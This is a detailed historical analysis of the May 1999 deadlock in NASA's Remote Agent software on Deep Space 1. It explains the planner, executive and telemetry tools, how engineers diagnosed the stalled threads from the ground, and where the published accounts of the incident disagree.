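# Diagnosing the 1999 Remote Agent executive deadlock on Deep Space 1

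## Deep Space 1, the Remote Agent and its plan

On 18 May 1999 the Remote Agent, an artificial-intelligence program that had been controlling NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for about 20 hours, stopped carrying out its plan. Two sequences of instructions in the program were each waiting for the other, a state called deadlock. Its developers found the cause the same day, with the spacecraft nearly 120 million kilometres away, and three days later they ran a shorter test that completed the experiment.

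NASA launched Deep Space 1 on 24 October 1998, mainly to test 12 technologies that it described as high-risk. The mission was the first in the New Millennium Program, a series of flights for testing new technology. The best known of the 12 technologies was the ion engine, which pushes a spacecraft by expelling electrically charged gas. The thrust is very weak but can continue for weeks, and according to NASA's fact sheet no earlier spacecraft had used such an engine as its main propulsion. The Remote Agent was another of the technologies. NASA's Ames Research Center developed it with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission.

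Controllers normally run a spacecraft by sending it sequences, which are lists of commands in time order. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, this takes large, highly skilled teams, because somebody has to check every sequence against all the known limits of the spacecraft. If a part fails during routine flight, the spacecraft usually has to wait for the same teams to resolve the problem. NASA wanted to move much of this work on board. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, lists the tasks as generating activities, putting them in sequence, analysing the state of the spacecraft and recovering from failures. Doug Bernard, who managed the Remote Agent at JPL, said in JPL's announcement of the test that the technology might allow missions that had recently seemed too elaborate or too costly. Nayak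 and colleagues also wanted to lower both the real risk of using such a program on later missions and the risk that engineers perceived.

The Remote Agent originally had a larger role, and from December 1995 its developers belonged to the team writing the main software for Deep Space 1. In March 1997, the project adopted the software of an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). Deep Space 1 therefore carried two programs. The conventional flight software, written in C, ran the spacecraft throughout the mission. The Remote Agent, written in Lisp, would run on top of it for a few days and send it commands. The whole effort, from the first prototype in 1995, cost $8 million.

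### From a goal to single commands

The Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis component named Livingstone. Following one goal through them shows what each did.

Controllers stored goals in a file called the mission profile. For the flight, it held only two: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. For the first goal, Deep Space 1 could find its position by photographing asteroids with known orbits and measuring where they appeared against the stars. The controllers didn't specify asteroids or cameras in the goal, so the planner had to supply those details.

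The planner worked from a model, a description of what the spacecraft could do and which activities required which others. It derived from the model that finding the orbit required pictures of asteroids. The model did not include which asteroids to photograph, so the planner queried the navigation software. It then added an activity named "MICAS take OPNAV images" to the plan (MICAS was the camera, and OPNAV is short for optical navigation). The model also required the camera to point at the asteroid during the pictures. If the spacecraft would otherwise have been facing elsewhere, the planner added a turn, using the attitude-control software's estimate of the turn's length. When there was time to photograph only some of the asteroids, it rejected the low-priority ones.

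The finished plan went to the executive, which broke each activity into smaller steps when it was due, and finally into single commands to the flight software. For the asteroid pictures, the executive commanded a number of snapshots while checking that the camera stayed on. The steps could depend on circumstances, as in the procedure Bernard and colleagues print for reaching a given thrust level. If the engine is in standby, the executive makes sure power is available, sends the thrust level, and changes the attitude-control mode only after confirmation that the engine has reached that level. If the engine is already thrusting, the executive just sends one command to change the level. Much of the executive's work consisted of waiting for a confirmation or for another activity to finish.

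Livingstone received a copy of each command and sensor readings that other software had already reduced to rough categories such as high, low or nominal. For example, if the executive had just commanded the camera's power on, Livingstone used its model to predict what the switch and current sensors should show. If the readings didn't match, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that would explain them, and reported this to the executive. On request it also supplied a repair, sometimes as simple as repeating the command or resetting a device. The diagnosis and repair could happen while the original activity was still running, if the plan had left enough spare time.

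If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that took the failure into account. The Remote Agent could therefore respond to trouble quickly through Livingstone or slowly through the planner, but the executive had to start either response. Livingstone's model for the flight covered only hardware, such as switches, sensors, thrusters, valves and the ion engine, so it could not diagnose a fault in the executive's own code.

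### The form of a plan

The planner laid out a plan on parallel timelines, one for each aspect of the spacecraft that changed over time, such as its attitude (the direction it pointed), the camera's mode or the state of the ion engine. Each timeline held a series of tokens, each representing an activity or state that occupied an interval of time. The planner handled activities such as "thrusting" and states such as "standby" in the same way because both last for some time and can use up resources.

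What made this more than a timetable was that each kind of token came with conditions on its neighbours. Bernard and colleagues give the thrusting token as their example. Let *T* be a period of thrust, *A* and *B* two periods of engine standby, and *P* a period in which the spacecraft points steadily at one target. A legal plan may contain *T* only if it also contains *A*, *B* and *P* such that

- end of *A* = start of *T*
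- end of *T* = start of *B*
- start of *P* ≤ start of *T*, and end of *T* ≤ end of *P*

Standby must come immediately before and after the thrust, and steady pointing must last throughout the thrust. The thrust also needs 2,416 watts, which the planner had to fit within the power expected from the solar panels.

The pointing token also requires one turn before it and another after it. One period of thrust therefore adds several other tokens to the plan, which require more of their own. The planner started from an incomplete plan that held the goals and the state of the spacecraft. It added tokens and constraints until the plan was complete and consistent, undoing earlier choices when it ran into a contradiction. The model used in flight was more detailed than the printed example, with separate tokens for starting the engine up and shutting it down, and another for a timer that limited the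 thrust.

The plan could give a range of times within which an activity had to start or finish, so that a slow turn would not ruin the rest of the plan. The executive therefore had to determine the actual times as it carried out the plan. For instance, shutting down the engine was an activity in the plan, and it happened when the executive reached that activity.

The plans were small enough for an engineer to go through by hand. Bernard and colleagues put them at 15 to 25 executable activities, 50 to 80 tokens and 90 to 134 constraints. Producing one was still heavy work for a computer in space. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes, using about a quarter of the processor's time.

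### Threads, and how they can block each other

The executive had to keep several activities going at once, so its programmers divided it into threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program. Deep Space 1 had one main processor, so the threads took turns running, and a scheduler in the Lisp system determined when one paused and another continued. Programmers cannot normally predict where a thread will pause.

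Threads coordinated through events, which are signals that something has changed. For example, an activity that needed a switch to be on registered this requirement with the executive. The executive kept a database of the spacecraft's state, and any change in it that broke the requirement produced an event. A thread that watched for such events then interrupted the activity and tried to turn the switch back on.

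Two cooks in a noisy restaurant kitchen can illustrate the trouble that threads can cause. Each cook represents a thread and works through her own list of steps. They cannot hear each other, so each has a lamp that the other can make flash once. That flash represents an event. The first cook looks at the shelf for a tray of fish and, if it is not there, turns to her lamp and waits for the flash. The second cook puts the tray on the shelf, flashes the first cook's lamp, and then waits for a flash in return before she starts the next tray.

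This works night after night. Then one evening the first cook finds the shelf empty, and while she is turning round to watch her lamp, the tray arrives and the lamp flashes. She misses the flash and waits for another, which will not come because her colleague is now watching her own lamp. This is a deadlock, in which each waits for the other and neither can go on. The flaw in their lists that caused it is a race condition, which means that the outcome depends on who acts first. If the tray had come a moment earlier or later, nothing would have gone wrong.

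To prevent this, the second cook must not touch the shelf or the lamp from the moment the first cook looks until the first cook is watching the lamp. In a program, a series of instructions protected in this way is called a critical section. While one thread is inside it, no other thread may interfere.

### The scenario and the week available for it

The team had originally prepared two scenarios for the flight. A 12-hour scenario was meant to build confidence. Controllers would make the plan on the ground, the executive and Livingstone would carry it out, and the ion engine would stay off. A six-day scenario was the full test, with planning on board, about four days of thrust and a series of simulated failures. In the first simulated failure, a camera switch would be stuck in the "on" position, and attempts to repair it would fail, forcing a new plan.

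In March 1999, two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project set new limits. It did not want the camera switched off, because of concerns about temperature, but the six-day scenario switched it off three times. It also wanted no more than about 12 hours of thrust, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for its asteroid encounter in July. The team therefore wrote a two-day scenario, essentially a compressed version of the six-day one. They made the simulated switch failure last for the whole scenario, so that the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. The new scenario resembled an ordinary stretch of the mission, with long periods of thrust and occasional sessions of asteroid pictures.

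The team had arranged to simulate the failures with false sensor readings, which the Remote Agent could not tell from real ones. The Remote Agent was also responsible for handling any real failure within its scope. Its thresholds for responding were slightly lower than those of the flight software's fault protection, so that it could try first. If it did not resolve a fault quickly enough, the fault protection would end the experiment and handle the fault itself.

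Three weeks had been set aside for this work, starting on 10 May. On 6 May an unrelated anomaly put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter, which left only the week of 17 May. To use it fully, the project agreed to drop the 12-hour scenario and go directly to the two-day one. Nayak and colleagues read this decision as strong evidence that the project had come to trust the program, but it was also all the schedule allowed. With only a week left, any problem would have to be found and dealt with within days.

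Deep Space 1's equipment made it hard to work quickly. The spacecraft had a 20 MHz processor and 128 megabytes of memory, of which the Remote Agent could use 32 megabytes and up to 45% of the processor's time. Nayak and colleagues give the data rates during the experiment as about 1 kilobit per second up to the spacecraft and 4 kilobits per second down. At the uplink rate, the Remote Agent's program file, 4.7 megabytes after compression, would take more than ten hours to send. A radio signal took nearly seven minutes each way. There was no contact while the spacecraft was turned towards an asteroid for pictures, but its main antenna pointed at Earth during thrust.

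### The off switch and the levels of control

All messages between the Remote Agent and the flight software passed through the Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) manager, a small program that was part of the flight software and had been on board since launch. It responded to three commands. "Start" made it unpack the Remote Agent and hand over control, "stop" was for ending the experiment cleanly, and "abort" was for killing the Remote Agent if something went wrong. Outside the experiment, the manager discarded any message meant for the Remote Agent, so the rest of the flight software did not have to account for whether the Remote Agent was running.

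Either the ground or the on-board fault protection could shut off the whole experiment with a single command. The RAX manager would then cut the Remote Agent's communication with the flight software before stopping the program. Given this safeguard, Bernard and colleagues thought the Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or transmission capacity, or by sending improper commands. Nayak and colleagues call this tight control an important factor in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back. This control also meant that nobody had to switch off the Remote Agent before investigating misbehavior that did no harm.

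Controllers also had a choice of how much to leave to the program. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in the later edition of *Remote Agent Experiment*, set out six levels:

| Level | What people on the ground prepare | What the planner does | What the executive does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Direct commands | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | A sequence of commands | Nothing | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | A plan, sent up as a script | Nothing | Runs the plan |
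| 4 | A plan, sent to the planner as goals | Confirms it and passes it on | Runs the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | Completes it | Runs the plan |
| 6 | Goals only | Makes the plan | Runs the plan |

The lower levels also had a use of their own, because the executive had to demonstrate in flight that it could accept low-level commands from the ground. Operators could therefore send the Remote Agent individual instructions. The team had planned to begin at level 3 with the 12-hour scenario and move up to level 6 once that had gone well. The 12-hour scenario was dropped, so the first run in space began at level 6.

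## What the ground could see

When a program hangs on an ordinary computer, a programmer can usually stop it with a debugger and look at what each thread is doing. Nobody could do this on Deep Space 1 because, as Nayak and colleagues explain, the developers had removed the debugger, compiler and windowing system from the flight version of Lisp to fit the Remote Agent into its 32 megabytes of memory. Controllers therefore depended on telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends to the ground about its own state and actions. The developers had to decide before the flight what the telemetry would contain, and they had to write tools to make it readable.

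Bernard and colleagues write that these tools were meant to give the mission operations team, most of whom had not worked on the Remote Agent, an easily understood summary of the spacecraft's status. The tools were also meant to give the developers enough detail about the software to recognise and debug a problem quickly.

### What the Remote Agent sent

The Remote Agent sent a packet of data for each significant event. The packets covered

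- planning: its start, its end and the planner's progress in between
- execution: the start of a plan or of one step in it, with the time
- hardware: changes in the states that Livingstone inferred, such as a valve going from "nominal" to "possibly stuck closed"
- communication: messages among the planner, the executive and Livingstone, and between the Remote Agent and the flight software.

The components also sent heartbeats, messages that only confirm that a component is still running, with Deep Space 1's normal telemetry. These helped controllers distinguish a crashed program from one that was running but had no events to report. However, a heartbeat from the executive could not show that all its threads were making progress.

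The Remote Agent's telemetry averaged only 10 bits per second, about one four-hundredth of what the spacecraft could transmit at the time. At that rate, plain text would arrive at little more than one character per second, or roughly 100 kilobytes a day. The packets used a compact binary format, which software on the ground translated into text.

The Remote Agent also kept a text log on board, about 1 megabyte in size, with a more detailed trace of the execution. Each plan took up roughly another 100 kilobytes. A routine mission would need to store only one plan at a time, but the team kept them all for later study. Controllers could request the log during the experiment or wait until the end. At 4 kilobits per second, sending 1 megabyte would occupy the whole link for more than half an hour. While the Remote Agent was running, people mostly followed it through the packets. The log files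 had reached the ground by 4 p.m. on 21 May, two and a half hours after the second run ended.

### Following the plan and the hardware

Bernard and colleagues call PacketView the most fundamental of the ground tools. It showed each packet as one line of scrolling text, coloured by type. Users could read the latest lines to see what the Remote Agent had just done, search for earlier ones, or open a line to see its full contents in a readable layout.

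PacketView also helped people judge whether they were seeing everything. The packets carried consecutive numbers, so if packet 212 was followed by packet 215, two were missing. PacketView marked such gaps with a line in a distinct colour. A bar on the screen showed when the spacecraft had sent the latest packet, when the ground had received it, and how much time had passed since.

ExecView showed whether the plan was on schedule. It drew the plan's parallel timelines, with each token as a block whose colour marked it as in the future, executing, completed or overdue. When an activity started or finished at a different time than expected, ExecView calculated the effect on later activities, using the same method as the planner. For example, if a turn before a period of thrust took ten minutes longer than planned, the thrust and whatever followed it might also have to start later. ExecView could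 show this as soon as it had the turn's end time.

To see the condition of the hardware, the team used Stanley, which displayed a diagram of the spacecraft's components. A user could open a component to see its parts or close it again. The colours were

- blue for a working device that was switched off
- green for a working device that was switched on
- yellow for a failure from which the device could recover
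- purple for a failure that left it degraded
- red for a permanent failure.

When Livingstone detected a fault, Stanley opened an alert box, and clicking on the entry opened the diagram at the faulty part. Clicking on a component showed a history of its changes. Stanley could not show continuous quantities, such as the charge left in a battery.

The telemetry contained much less information about the hardware than Stanley displayed. It included only the independent variables of Livingstone's model, which determine the rest. In such a model, for example, a device must be receiving power if its supply works and its switch is on, so the spacecraft does not need to report the power separately. The team ran a second copy of Livingstone on the ground to compute the other variables from the telemetry for Stanley.

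The team also produced a file of predicted events. Because the Remote Agent chose the exact times as it ran, people watching the telemetry might not know when to expect an action. The file listed the low-level commands the Remote Agent would issue, along with the high-level actions it had been told to carry out. It was used mainly for staffing. If the ion engine was due to start on a certain morning, the operations centre could have somebody at the station that monitored it.

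### Following the planner

The planner worried the Deep Space 1 team more than the Remote Agent's other two components did, because it was the furthest from the timed sequences they were used to. The Remote Agent's developers therefore gave them a ground copy of the planner. It ran the same code as the one on board and could use the spacecraft's live telemetry to repeat what the on-board planner was doing. Operators could use it to predict how the planner would perform in flight.

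The ground planner also needed the asteroid files and turn estimates that the onboard planner got from other software. It received these through Papabed, a testbed that reproduced the spacecraft's software and simulated its devices.

The team could watch a plan take shape on a simple graph called PS Graph, which plotted the depth of the planner's search against the total number of steps it had taken so far. Depth is the number of choices in force at a given moment, such as where to place an activity in time. It fell when the planner backtracked, which means undoing a choice because of a contradiction.

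On a plot of search depth against steps, a planner that never has to undo a choice goes one level deeper with every step and produces a straight line at 45 degrees. If it reaches a contradiction after 30 steps and has to return to level 25, the line drops, then climbs again to the right of the diagonal. One or two such drops cause little delay. If the planner keeps returning to the same levels, it may be thrashing, which means trying alternatives without getting closer to a complete plan. The flight planner always undid its most recent choice first, so it could take a great many steps to correct a mistake made early in the search. An operator who saw the line move sideways for a long time had reason to expect that the planner would run out of time.

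Bernard and colleagues were surprised at how much such a simple graph could show, both during development and under the stress of the flight. They recommend that later missions design several such displays, particularly if a smaller ground team will look after an autonomous spacecraft.

### The planner's detour on 17 May

In the first hours of the experiment, PS Graph showed that the planner was backtracking far more often on the spacecraft than it had on the ground. A packet confirmed at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May that the two-day scenario had started, and the planner began work on its first plan soon afterwards. The team had run the same scenario on Papabed the day before, so they could compare the two searches on one graph. The Papabed line looked as they expected, but the spacecraft line departed from the diagonal much more because of the extra backtracking.

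Some backtracking was normal because the scenario left little spare time between activities, so the planner could not fit everything in at the first attempt. The difference between the two runs was harder to explain, because the planner's code was the same and, as far as anyone knew, conditions on the spacecraft were practically identical to those on the testbed.

The team had good reason to be nervous. In the last months before the flight, they had found many cases in which the planner worked correctly but thrashed until its time ran out. They had designed the two-day scenario to avoid such cases, but their tests still indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of the possible times for making a new plan. Although they had a contingency procedure ready, a failure on the first plan would have been a poor start for a program meant to win the operators' trust.

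The planner finished, and the plan was correct. The team later traced the difference between the flight and ground runs to a navigation file that listed the asteroids to be photographed. The copy on the spacecraft did not match the copy on Papabed, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem in flight than it had on the ground.

Because both planners ran the same code, the mismatch in the graph suggested that their inputs differed. This narrowed the search for a cause, since the planner had only a few inputs: its goals, the spacecraft's starting state, and the answers it received from the navigation and attitude-control software. The mismatch also shows a weakness in relying on a ground copy, because the copy's predictions depend on the data it is given, and the team had unknowingly rehearsed with the wrong file.

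Nayak and colleagues saw the episode as a success because it showed that the planner could cope with a last-minute change in its goals. Bernard and colleagues agreed, but admitted that their own unease had been "a surprising mirror of the autonomy critics' objections", since they too were uncomfortable with a program whose behaviour they could not fully predict. They answered that the planner had never handled this combination of pictures, but that they had tested how it planned each one, and that people can build confidence in a complex behaviour from confidence in its parts.

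That answer is reasonable for the asteroid file, but not for the planner in general. One of the late problems that Bernard and colleagues describe arose only for particular combinations of three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time left before the next session of asteroid pictures, and the length of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid. Their automatically generated tests had covered every pair of values but could still miss a problem that depended on all three. The correct plan on 17 May is evidence that the planner could handle one unrehearsed set of goals, but we can infer little from it about how often other sets would have caused trouble.

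### Where the tools went wrong

ExecView was less reliable in flight. It sometimes showed the team the wrong progress through the plan, partly because of how the telemetry was designed. Most packets described only a change, so people or programs needed the earlier packets to interpret them. This saved capacity, but one lost packet could make later ones misleading.

If the packet marking the end of a turn did not arrive, ExecView would keep showing the turn as executing and eventually colour it as overdue. It might also push back the activities that depended on the turn, even though the spacecraft had already moved on to them. The display would look much the same if the executive had stalled. To tell a lost packet from a stall, an operator would have to look for a gap in PacketView or check whether later activities had begun.

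The developers had originally written ExecView to debug the executive during development, and it had no provision for missing packets. Bernard and colleagues conclude that a future version would have to handle them. One remedy would have been for the spacecraft to send the status of the whole plan from time to time, so that each update corrected any error on the ground. By their figures, sending it every half hour would have increased the telemetry by less than 1%, leaving aside exact times and the overhead of each packet. A plan had at most 80 tokens, and ExecView used four colours, which takes two bits per token, so the full status would fit into 160 bits, as much as the Remote Agent sent in 16 seconds. The team found on 21 May that messages inside the spacecraft could also go missing.

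Before the flight, the team rehearsed with the tools in two operational readiness tests, dress rehearsals for the operators. They ran the Remote Agent on a testbed with spare flight hardware and sent its data to workstations in the mission control centre. The first test covered the procedures for starting the Remote Agent and the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario, and the second covered the whole two-day scenario. Nayak and colleagues report that the tools performed well and that the team dealt with a number of shortcomings before the flight. The team evidently did not fix ExecView's trouble with missing packets. This problem would appear only when packets were missing, so a test with some deliberately removed probably would have revealed it.

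To keep the public informed during the experiment, software turned important events into short plain-English descriptions, posted them on a website and e-mailed them to 2,000 subscribers. Team members received even shorter versions on their pagers. The website also had a timeline display modelled on ExecView, where visitors could click on any event to see what the Remote Agent had planned at that moment. Because time was short, the developers designed these tools only for the expected course of the experiment, including the simulated failures, so they did not accurately show the real software problems. The tools did work without changes when the team later wrote a new scenario.

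Much of this came from starting work on the tools late. Bernard and colleagues write that most of the ground tools arrived late in development and that many felt poorly integrated. They judged that only the tools that displayed or interpreted the data in the most obvious way were of high value. PacketView, which listed the packets and marked the gaps, fits this description well, as does PS Graph, which plotted two numbers that the planner already produced.

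### Debugging through telemetry from the start

Bernard and colleagues advise future teams to design the telemetry early and to use it as the main or even only way to debug the system during integration, testing and operations. Their reason is that a developer on a workstation can open a debugger or add code to print a missing value, and so may never notice that the telemetry lacks it. The team then discovers the omission in flight, when it is very hard to correct. A developer who has only the telemetry will notice the omission during the first difficult bug.

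Nayak and colleagues recall that problems with Lisp became harder for the Remote Agent's developers to solve as the testbeds came closer to the spacecraft's configuration, because the developers could see less of what the program was doing. They already relied on telemetry for some purposes. For example, they had built a program that ran test scenarios overnight without supervision and monitored the telemetry stream to determine when to stop each test, though people still took a long time to read the results.

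Bernard and colleagues also advise teams to build the ground tools well before the flight and to use them as a primary means of testing a complex system and learning to operate it. They say these tools must be robust, as must the planner, the executive and Livingstone. For telemetry, they recommend generating the necessary code automatically from a specification, which helped them a great deal where they did it.

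The telemetry had gaps, but it included the messages passed between the components and to the flight software. Bernard and colleagues say these messages let them quickly diagnose both anomalies that followed, the first on the morning of 18 May.

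## Recognising the stall and narrowing down its cause

Once the planner had finished its first plan on Monday 17 May, the two-day scenario ran smoothly for the rest of the day and into the night. The Remote Agent first responded to the simulated failure of the camera switch with a new plan. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), this plan allowed for the power the camera would keep using. The executive then turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, had the camera photograph them while there was no contact with Earth, and started the ion engine.

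The public website showed two log lines about the switch. In one, the switch had failed and could not recover, and in the other it was on. A reader in *Lisp in space!* (1999), a newsgroup thread that Erann Gat of JPL had started, thought the lines contradicted each other. Chuck Fry of the Remote Agent team explained that the simulated failure was the switch being stuck on.

Nayak and colleagues report that the Remote Agent team watched the experiment around the clock. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, almost 20 hours after the start, the team realised that the executive had not told the ion engine to stop at the time the plan called for.

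No packet reported the missed shutdown, because the spacecraft sent packets only when events occurred. To notice it, somebody had to know roughly when the shutdown was due. ExecView or the file of predicted events could have supplied the time, but the team's reports do not record what people were looking at. The stall may have begun before the shutdown was due. The executive has little to do but wait during a long period of thrust, so until the next action was due it would probably have sent much the same telemetry whether or not it had stalled.

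The known times, all in Pacific Daylight Time, are

- Monday, 11:04 am: a packet confirms that the scenario has started
- Tuesday, about 7:00 am: the team notices that the engine is still thrusting
- Tuesday, 4:10 pm: a command from the ground stops the experiment
- Tuesday, late afternoon: the team identifies the cause.

SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's 19 May status report, gives the time of the stop. That time means the team left the stalled program running for about nine hours.

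### Ruling out causes

The missing shutdown command could have had several causes. Bernard and colleagues write that the team saw immediately that the Remote Agent had stopped executing its plan, and could rule out other explanations. They don't list the packets behind each conclusion. The table's second column contains what they state in their final report, and the third contains evidence reconstructed from how the Remote Agent worked.

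| Possible cause | Stated in the final report | Reconstructed evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The spacecraft had a fault | The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger | The on-board fault protection had not ended the experiment, as it would have for a fault left unresolved |
| The Remote Agent had crashed | It was still running | Its heartbeats would have stopped after a crash |
| The executive had aborted the plan | Ruled out | An abort would have led to standby and a request for a new plan |
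| The executive had failed to send one command | Ruled out | Activities that did not depend on the engine would have continued |
| Plan execution was blocked | Execution had stopped in some unanticipated way | The program still sent telemetry, but steps of the plan no longer started or finished |

Bernard and colleagues mention the spacecraft's health as a matter of safety, so listing it here as an excluded cause is part of the reconstruction. The team did not have to rely on the Remote Agent for this information. An appendix to their report lists other telemetry channels that were active for the experiment and, judging by their names, covered the status of the data bus, ion engine, power distribution and attitude control. A broken engine also would not have explained why the executive had sent no shutdown command.

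An abort would have been easy to notice, because going into standby presumably meant shutting down the engine, and the planner would have started sending progress messages. On Tuesday morning the engine was still thrusting.

If the executive had sent the command but the flight software had never received it, the team could have seen the command go out, because the telemetry included the messages between the two programs. Livingstone would also have received its copy and reported a fault when the readings showed the engine still running. If the executive had skipped only this command and was otherwise working, activities on the plan's other parallel timelines should have continued. The final report mentions only a failure to send, but the same telemetry could have ruled out a loss on the way.

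The remaining possibility was a blocked plan. JPL's status report, reprinted by SpaceDaily, describes the component that issued commands as suspended while other parts of the software kept operating. The team had narrowed the search to the part of the executive that carried out plans, but did not yet know the cause. A thread might have been waiting for an event that would never come, or repeating the same few instructions forever. The team could not easily use the packets to distinguish these cases, because neither would have produced a new event to report. They had to find out what the threads were doing at that moment.

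### Stopping the program or questioning it

Controllers could have ended the experiment at once with a single command, or left the Remote Agent running and tried to get information out of it. The team's reports do not describe the discussion of these options, but the system's design shows most of what each could gain or lose.

The team had good reasons to stop. The executive had to start every repair that Livingstone suggested, so while it was stalled the Remote Agent might not have been able to handle a real hardware failure, and the flight software's fault protection would have had to do so instead. The engine was also still thrusting after it should have stopped, and the project had limited the thrust to about 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on course for July's asteroid encounter. The reports do not record when the engine was shut down. The team had only until the end of the week, and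 querying the program meant sending commands to software that had just failed in a way nobody had expected.

But stopping the program would have destroyed the best evidence, the state of each thread, because the spacecraft would then have freed the Remote Agent's memory. The onboard log traced what the executive had done, but it may not have recorded what each thread was waiting for. The team had never seen this stall on the ground, so they could not count on reproducing it on a testbed. Stopping the program too early might have left them unable to explain the stall.

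The team could wait because the spacecraft was healthy and the off switch was still available. The timing was also fortunate, because commands could get through during thrust. If the executive had stalled during the asteroid pictures, the spacecraft would have been out of contact with Earth and dependent on the stalled executive to turn it back.

The team decided to query the program using the executive's ability to accept low-level commands, which did not depend on the plan. The cancelled 12-hour scenario would have demonstrated this ability with a script that flipped a switch.

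It also showed that the executive had not stopped as a whole, since it could still process a command from the ground. Some of its threads must have been running while those that carried out the plan were stuck. JPL's description of a suspended component was therefore a little too broad.

### What the team asked

The official accounts give little detail about how the team queried the spacecraft. Bernard et al. and Nayak et al. write only that the team obtained more information about the problem, and JPL's status report mentions "diagnostic data". None of them gives the text of the commands, the number sent, or the replies.

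Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist at Ames, said in JPL's later announcement that the Remote Agent had helped by "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug". The announcement goes further, describing this as the program diagnosing its own problems. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because Livingstone could diagnose only hardware. The list was more likely information about the program's state, which people then interpreted.

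The only detailed description comes from Ron Garret, who was called Erann Gat at the time of the flight. He had led the executive's early development and designed the language for programming it. In *Lisping at JPL* (Garret, 2002), he warns that his view is personal and "highly biased". He had spent years promoting Lisp at JPL and left after losing that argument, so he had an interest in showing what Lisp could do.

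*Lisping at JPL* credits a read-eval-print loop on the spacecraft, calling it "invaluable in finding and fixing the problem". Such a loop is a prompt that reads an expression in the programming language, runs it and prints the result. A programmer can use it, for example, to check the value of a variable in a running program without having prepared for that check in advance.

Garret described the procedure in *LISP in Space*, a 2022 interview on the CoRecursive podcast. The team sat in a conference room and argued until they agreed on a batch of commands, which several layers of management then had to approve. A trained operator typed in the commands, which went to the spacecraft through one of the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network. The team waited for the reply, studied it and began again.

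By his account, they first asked for a backtrace, which lists the function calls a program is in the middle of. They also asked for a list of all the running processes and what each waiting process was waiting for. When the data came back, the problem was "almost immediately obvious", because one process was waiting for something that should already have happened. The ordinary telemetry lacked this information. It fits the official finding that two threads were each waiting for the other.

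It is less certain that the spacecraft had a Lisp prompt, since the developers had removed the compiler and debugger from the flight version. Lisp can still interpret a typed expression without a compiler, though, and two details from Bernard and colleagues make Garret's claim more plausible. In ground tests, the team made the Remote Agent execute a Lisp script that deliberately used up memory and other resources. The executive also had a timeline called "EXEC_Eval" with a type of activity for processing a script, and "eval" is the Lisp function that runs an expression. These details don't prove that operators could type expressions in flight, but they suggest that the program could run Lisp code that was not part of its normal plan.

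Garret's prompt may then be a programmer's description of what the official reports call low-level commanding. It would not have been a full debugger, and it could have produced a backtrace only if the flight version still included the necessary functions. With several threads, one could have handled the prompt while others were stuck.

### How far to trust Garret's memory

Garret's figures vary between his accounts. The abstract of his Google talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment* (Garret, 2012), gives different figures from both the essay and the interview. The table compares his figures with those JPL published in 1999.

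| | JPL, 1999 | Essay, 2002 | Talk, 2012 | Interview, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from Earth | nearly 75 million miles | 100 million miles | 60 million miles | 150 million miles |
| Signal there and back | about 13 minutes (calculated) | not given | 45 minutes | one hour |
| Time in control | 29 hours, then 6 on Friday | two days | three days | three days planned |

JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, published on the day the test began, gives the first distance. NASA's project page gives "more than" 60 million miles, so the talk's distance has some support, but its signal time is too long for that distance. A signal would take under 11 minutes to travel 60 million miles and back, and a 45-minute round trip would require a distance of about 250 million miles. Garret may have remembered how long the team waited for an answer, including work on the ground,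 but in the interview he gives half an hour in each direction as the signal's travel time.

With a round trip of 13 minutes, the distance alone would have allowed about 40 exchanges during the nine hours of diagnosis. The data rates were not a serious obstacle either, since a 300-character command takes between two and three seconds to send at 1 kilobit per second. If the team managed only a few exchanges, as Garret's description suggests, most of the time went into deciding what to ask, getting approval and understanding the answers.

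The interview transcript attributes the remark "my memory of the details here are fairly fuzzy" to the host, but it is almost certainly Garret's, because the host had not been there. Garret's description of the process dump is believable because it matches the fault and he knew the executive well. His numbers and his account of how Tuesday ended are much less reliable.

### How the first run ended

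Garret recalls in the interview that the team sent an event to free the stalled program and that it then continued through the scenario. *Lisping at JPL* also refers to finding and fixing the problem while the Remote Agent was in control. *Very Remote Debugging*, a retelling based on that essay, recasts the fix as a repair of the running code that let the experiments finish.

The accounts from 1999 contradict this. According to JPL's status report, the ground team retrieved the diagnostic data and then halted the experiment. Bernard and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues give the same order of events, and both record that the project later declined to send corrected code to the spacecraft. The team prepared a procedure in case the stall came back during Friday's run, and Garret may have mixed that up with Tuesday's events. Somebody may also have tried to free the program before the halt,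 and the reports omit it. But the first run did not reach the end of its scenario.

The final report's appendix on operating times conflicts with other accounts of when the first run ended. It lists the run as lasting 62 hours, from 5 am on Monday 17 May to 7 pm on Wednesday 19 May. According to the report's main text, however, the team decided on Tuesday to stop the experiment, and JPL's status report puts the halt at 4:10 pm that day. JPL's announcement of 7 June is consistent with that time, as it reports 29 hours of operation starting at 11 am on Monday, which would end at 4 pm on Tuesday.

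The starting time in the appendix is also wrong, or refers to something else, because it is at least five hours before the packet that confirmed the start. JPL had announced a 48-hour test, due to finish late on Wednesday morning, so the appendix may list the period reserved for the experiment, with a margin at each end, instead of the period in which the Remote Agent ran. Bernard and colleagues do not explain the entry, but the evidence for a stop on Tuesday afternoon is clearly stronger.

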